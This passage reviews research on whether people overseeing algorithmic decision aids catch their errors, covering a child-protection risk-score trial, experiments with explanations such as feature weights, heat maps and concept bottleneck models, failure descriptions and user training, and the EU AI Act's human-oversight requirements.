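The researchers then checked hospital records across the state. The paper's abstract reports a 29% fall in child injuries when workers had access to the score. In the main results for the full sample, hospital admissions involving an injury fell by only 21%, from 0.17 per child to 0.13, and the evidence for that fall is borderline (p = 0.068). A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Access to the score therefore probably reduced harm, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

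When workers had the score, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. The children whom workers decided not to investigate also had fewer of the relevant hospital visits afterwards. Workers seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. They did not get these results by following the score, since they investigated about 30% of reports with or without it and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores when they could see the scores.

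The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When the score was available, workers mentioned siblings and custody more often and used more words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, letting them concentrate on what had changed. Almost all the benefits came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

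The trial and the bail study may seem to contradict each other, but they made different comparisons:

| | Bail judges | Child-protection teams |
|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | A risk score and a recommendation to release or detain | A risk score without a recommendation |
| Who decided | One judge | A team of about six |
| Main comparison | People with the algorithm against the algorithm alone | People with the algorithm against people without it |
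| Result | Worse on average, but better for 10% of judges | Less harm to children |

Both results could hold in the same office. A score can improve people's decisions even if the score alone would have done better still.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Their assumptions favoured the algorithm. For example, they assumed that no child would have been worse off for missing an investigation that only the workers would have ordered. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, workers who saw the score still did slightly better than the score alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

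The workers' decisions not to investigate high-scoring children are the trial's closest equivalent to overrides. Among children with the maximum score of 20 whom workers chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers could not see the score and 0.1 above when they could. The numbers are small and the difference is again borderline (p = 0.070), but it suggests that workers who saw the score were better at recognising which of these children were safe.

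Knowing that the score left out the allegation may have helped, because workers could tell which facts could justify departing from the score. The trial can't confirm this, since every team had the same training. Working in a group may also have helped. Leaving the allegation out of the score may have helped too, because workers then had important information that the score lacked.

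## Whether explanations and training help users see errors

To find out whether users benefit from knowing how a system works, researchers have to compare users who are told with users who are not. Most researchers have informed users by showing an explanation beside each output, and a few by teaching them about the system.

### What an explanation could reveal

Four kinds of explanation are common:

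| Kind | What the user sees | A fault it could reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | How much each input raised or lowered the output | A sales forecast is high because of last year's festival | Any fact that is not an input |
| Heat map | The parts of an image that influenced the output most | The model relied on bone when it should have relied on the lungs | Why that part mattered |
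| Named concepts | Recognisable features that the system detected | The bird has a striped chest, but the system missed it | Features that are not on the list |
| Similar cases | Past cases that resemble this one | All the similar patients were adults, and this one is a child | Whether the resemblance matters |

For a simple system, the weights can be a complete explanation. Showing the shop manager the two sales figures behind her forecast would reveal the festival's effect. A neural network has too many weights to display, so developers usually calculate a simpler approximation of how it reached each output, and that approximation can be wrong.

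All four kinds of explanation describe how the system reached its output, not what is true, so they mainly supply undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the basis for the output rather than evidence that it is false. The user still has to compare the explanation with the case, notice any mismatch, and judge whether it matters enough to change the answer.

### Models with visible weights

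In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at catching its mistakes. The researchers had expected them to be better. In four online experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Both groups saw the same predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference between them had to come from the presentation.

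The model added $350,000 for each bathroom. This worked well for ordinary apartments, but the researchers also invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at $1.5 million. Anyone who saw the model's weights could have worked out that the second and third bathrooms accounted for $700,000 of that. The invented apartment has no true price, but the researchers were confident that the model's price was too high.

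Participants who saw a model with only two weights, for bathrooms and floor area, were the best at guessing what it would predict. They also valued the odd apartment at $1.48 million on average, almost exactly the model's price. The experiments differed in what participants did before giving their own estimate:

| Experiment | People | Procedure | Were people who saw the weights worse at correcting the price? |
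|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Guess the model's prediction, see it, then estimate the price | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices cut to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Estimate every price before seeing the model, then revise | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | See the prediction, then estimate the price; half also got a warning about odd apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

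The researchers suggest that the extra numbers on the screen drew attention away from the apartment itself. Another possible reason is that participants in the first two experiments could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they chose their own price. Those who couldn't see the weights seem to have wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the cramped layout, so they guessed lower, which gave them a better starting point for their own price. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect returned in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed the model's prediction.

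The warning in the fourth experiment was a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked participants to take it into account. Those who saw it moved further from the model's price. A computer can produce such a warning without having the right answer, since it only has to compare the case with past data. The shop's software could similarly flag any week whose forecast draws on a festival. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed the warning only for two apartments that the model had overpriced, so they did not test how often people would wrongly change a good prediction because the case was unusual.

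The model pulled participants towards its mistakes whether or not they could see its weights. It made them more accurate on ordinary apartments, but on a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which the model overpriced, they did worse than people who had no model.

### Heat maps over the wrong part of the body

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or COPD. They assessed two patients without AI and six with an AI model's predictions. Three of those six patients' predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced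 the prediction.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted areas of low bone density. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another biased model that tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and its heat map highlighted body fat.

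| | Accuracy without heat map | Accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. In a case shown by Michigan Engineering, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia even though the patient did not have it and the highlighted areas were outside the lungs.

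The heat maps may have made clinicians slightly more accurate when they used the biased models. The gain was about 2 percentage points, but it could be chance, because the margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without any AI.

A heat map leaves a lot for the user to work out. The clinician has to notice that the bright patch is over bone, remember that bones lose density with age, and conclude that the model is using age as a shortcut. The bias was simple enough to state in one sentence, such as "This model predicts pneumonia in almost everyone over 80," but the study did not test such a statement. The study also concentrated on clinicians who make treatment decisions, and according to The Hospitalist, other specialists might have understood the heat maps better.

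Heat maps don't always help specialists much. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

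### Explanations that make a wrong score convincing

An explanation can also make people more likely to accept a mistake. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six applicants for an office job. Participants read each CV and saw a suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how work experience, education, final grade, office software skills and English had each affected the score. When the score was too low, the researchers had lowered the bars too. For example, one applicant had an above-average grade and spoke fluent English, but the chart showed both lowering his score. The researchers expected participants to compare the chart with the CV and see that the score was wrong.

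Participants departed from wrong scores by 27 points on average, compared with 15 for accurate ones. Those who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't, even though they felt they understood the system better (3.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). The charts made no significant difference when the scores were accurate.

The researchers had not planned the analysis that found this effect. The data did not support their main hypothesis, that the charts would make wrong scores more surprising. The applicants' "true" suitability also came from only six graduate students. The finding is a reason to test explanations before using them, but it does not prove that they usually backfire.

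Hunsicker and colleagues also asked participants how surprising each score was. Surprise statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point increase in how far participants departed from wrong scores. This fits the idea that users need an expectation to compare with the output. However, participants answered this question after giving their own rating, so some may have called a score surprising because they had just disagreed with it.

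### Concepts that a user can check

A concept bottleneck model gives users something more concrete to check. It has two parts, and can be written as:

c = g(x), then y = f(c)

Here x is the case, c is a list of features that people can recognise, and y is the output. To identify a sparrow, such a model works as follows:

1. The first part, g, looks at a photograph and decides which of six features are present, such as a striped chest or a white throat.
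2. The second part, f, chooses the species from those six answers alone.
3. A user who can see stripes that the model missed switches that feature on, and f calculates the species again.

The third step lets a user of a concept bottleneck model correct a mistake and see whether the answer changes. With other explanations, such as a bar chart, she has to guess how much the mistake matters.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using features such as time pressure. The other told two species of sparrow apart. Everyone judged ten items without learning whether they were right, and the model was wrong about two of the ten. These are the percentages of correct answers (the first three figures in the last column are worked out from the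 study's rounded results, so they are approximate):

| What participants saw | Emails | Birds | Birds the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% | about 69% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% | about 55% |
| The answer and the features | 83% | 82% | about 50% |
| The answer and features they could change | 83% | 83% | 60% |

In the email study, seeing the model's features helped people resist its errors. When the model was wrong, participants who saw its features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. The bird study showed no such benefit. The gains there came from birds the model got right, and none of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. This may be because most people have read enough email to disagree with a model about it, but few know much about sparrows.

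In both studies, participants changed features the model had got wrong more often than those it had got right, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the wrong features and 5% of the correct ones. In the email study, where features such as whether a message is a "problem alert" are harder to judge, the figures were 22% and 9%.

Participants answered more accurately about birds when they changed features (88% correct) than when they didn't (79%), but their accuracy on emails was about the same either way (82% and 83%). About a third of the people who could change features never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy in the bird study to 86%, significantly higher than that of people who saw only the model's answer. But this compares the more active members of one group, who may also have been more motivated, with everyone in another.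 Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email study, so motivation is unlikely to explain the whole gain. However, extra effort may help more when the features are easy to see, so the email result is only partly reassuring.

The test also used favourable photographs. The researchers chose pictures that clearly showed all six features and checked the labels by hand. In the original collection, a bird photographed from behind could have the label "striped chest" because its species has one.

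### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how many wrong outputs a study includes. Suppose an explanation does nothing except make a user more willing to follow a system's yes-or-no advice, so that she accepts 90% of it instead of 80%, whether it is right or wrong. Her accuracy would change as follows:

| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
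|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 74% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 32% | 26% |

The same explanation can look helpful, useless or harmful depending on the test, even if a user catches half as many errors with it as without it in every test that contains wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the study included only correct advice, so it can't show whether the explanations would help clinicians recognise a wrong diagnosis.

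Persuasion doesn't explain every result. The applicant charts seem to have persuaded people, but clinicians in Jabbour's study were slightly more accurate with heat maps than without them, for both standard and biased models. The heat maps did little to protect clinicians from wrong outputs, but they didn't make them noticeably more gullible.

The explanations also differ in how much work they leave to the user, and one that contains all the information needed to expose an error can still be too much trouble to use. A user can check for a striped chest at a glance. Checking an applicant's chart means comparing five bars with a CV and deciding whether, say, a grade deserves a plus or a minus. Checking the apartment weights requires arithmetic and some idea of what a third bathroom is worth.

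Users also need to look at the case itself. This may be why showing participants the weights did no detectable harm when they had priced the apartments first or read a warning.

### Telling users where a system fails

Developers can tell users which kinds of cases the system gets wrong, instead of explaining individual outputs. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such descriptions with 225 people, who sorted hotel reviews into real and fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers and, for the kinds of cases the AI was bad at, a description of that weakness.

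Each participant judged 30 cases. The researchers controlled the AI's answers so that it was right about 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 in one weak group and 1 of 5 in the other. The weak groups followed simple rules:

| Task | First weak group | Second weak group |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
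| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The descriptions clearly helped people catch errors in only one of the six groups, the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart on their own, but did worse when they saw the AI's answers. With a description as well, they did about as well as people working alone. For reviews and birds, participants with descriptions were more accurate overall than people without any AI, but not significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without descriptions.

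A warning that an AI may be wrong is of little use to someone who doesn't know the right answer. The reviews are an exception because there were only two possible answers. If an AI is right about 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, a user can choose the opposite of what it recommends and be right about 80% of them. Participants apparently didn't do this consistently, since the descriptions didn't significantly improve accuracy on these reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions may not have made it clear enough how to respond to them.

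They recommend that descriptions be actionable, simple, and limited to failures that are common or serious. A warning about a seasonal error can meet all three criteria. A shop manager who reads "Forecasts for this week include last year's festival and are about 100 too high" knows which way to adjust and by how much, but could not learn this from "20% accurate for this type of case."

The descriptions may also take time to work. In the review task, participants who saw them became about 18 percentage points more accurate over the 30 cases, according to a trend line the researchers fitted afterwards. With only 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed moderate benefits. Because the descriptions appeared during the task, the study also didn't test whether people would remember them from a training course.

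Developers can rewrite a system's description whenever they update the system, and they can also teach users with examples. Cabrera and colleagues describe a method by Mozannar and colleagues that shows users cases from the regions where a model fails, so that users can test their beliefs about the model.

### Teaching users how a system works

Teaching users how a system works has had mixed results. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it when it behaved unsafely than drivers who knew only how to operate it. The paper's own experiment found a possible drawback to this kind of teaching.

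Forty-eight people wrote a cover letter with an AI writing assistant. Beforehand, half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it generated its suggestions (structural knowledge, in the terms used earlier). The researchers put a spelling or grammatical mistake in two of every five suggestions.

People who watched the longer video understood the assistant better, but their finished letters contained more errors per word, a moderate difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They also seem to have accepted more of the faulty suggestions. The letters were otherwise about equally good, and the two groups used the assistant in similar ways.

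Rismani and colleagues suggest that knowing more about the assistant may have led people to trust it too much. The evidence for this is thin. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and only 42% of the group with the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on accepting faulty suggestions, but with a sample of 48 they could easily have missed one. An earlier pilot with eight people found the opposite result, with faulty suggestions making up 11% of those accepted by people with the longer video and 22% of those accepted by the others.

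The lesson was also unrelated to the mistakes, which the researchers had added at random. Knowing how a language model continues a sentence could not help participants predict which suggestions would contain a mistake, and they needed only to read carefully. This resembles the experiment in which learning the invented physics of phasers did not help students operate the control panel. The lesson experiment shows that irrelevant structural knowledge may make people less careful, but not that knowledge of a system's actual weaknesses would.

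Learning why a system makes mistakes can lead people to trust it too much. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. Participants who saw the aid make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was reliable. Those who had learned why it might err trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

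Knowing why an aid makes an error can make the error seem excusable. A user who learns that an aid sometimes mistakes shadows for people may stop seeing its errors as a sign that it is useless, which protects her from algorithm aversion. To catch the errors, she also has to trust the aid less when a photograph contains shadows. Training that only raises or lowers her general trust in the aid won't teach her to do this.

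Lessons may also need feedback to work, and the weather forecasters who improved in 1975–76 had both lessons and feedback. Suman Pal, a hospital doctor who was not involved in Jabbour's study, told The Hospitalist that more research was needed on how to train clinicians to recognise AI's limitations.

### What the law asks of users

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, policing and decisions about public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

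- understand its capabilities and limits, and detect when it is not working properly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of any tools provided for this
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely

Article 26 also requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

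The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers of medical AI to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review the reasoning, according to the University of Michigan. In Jabbour's study, clinicians could review an explanation and reject the prediction, but the biased models still made them less accurate.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they require oversight that the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide. Requiring human oversight can then make a faulty system look acceptable, because everyone assumes that somebody will catch its mistakes.

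Article 14 is easier to defend if human oversight is one safeguard among several. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. People do catch some errors, but they also change correct outputs. Participants in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment moved an average of 15 points away from accurate scores, so letting people disregard outputs can introduce errors as well as remove them.

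Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to show evidence that their proposed human oversight will work. A hospital that planned to rely on its doctors to catch a biased model would first have to test whether they do.
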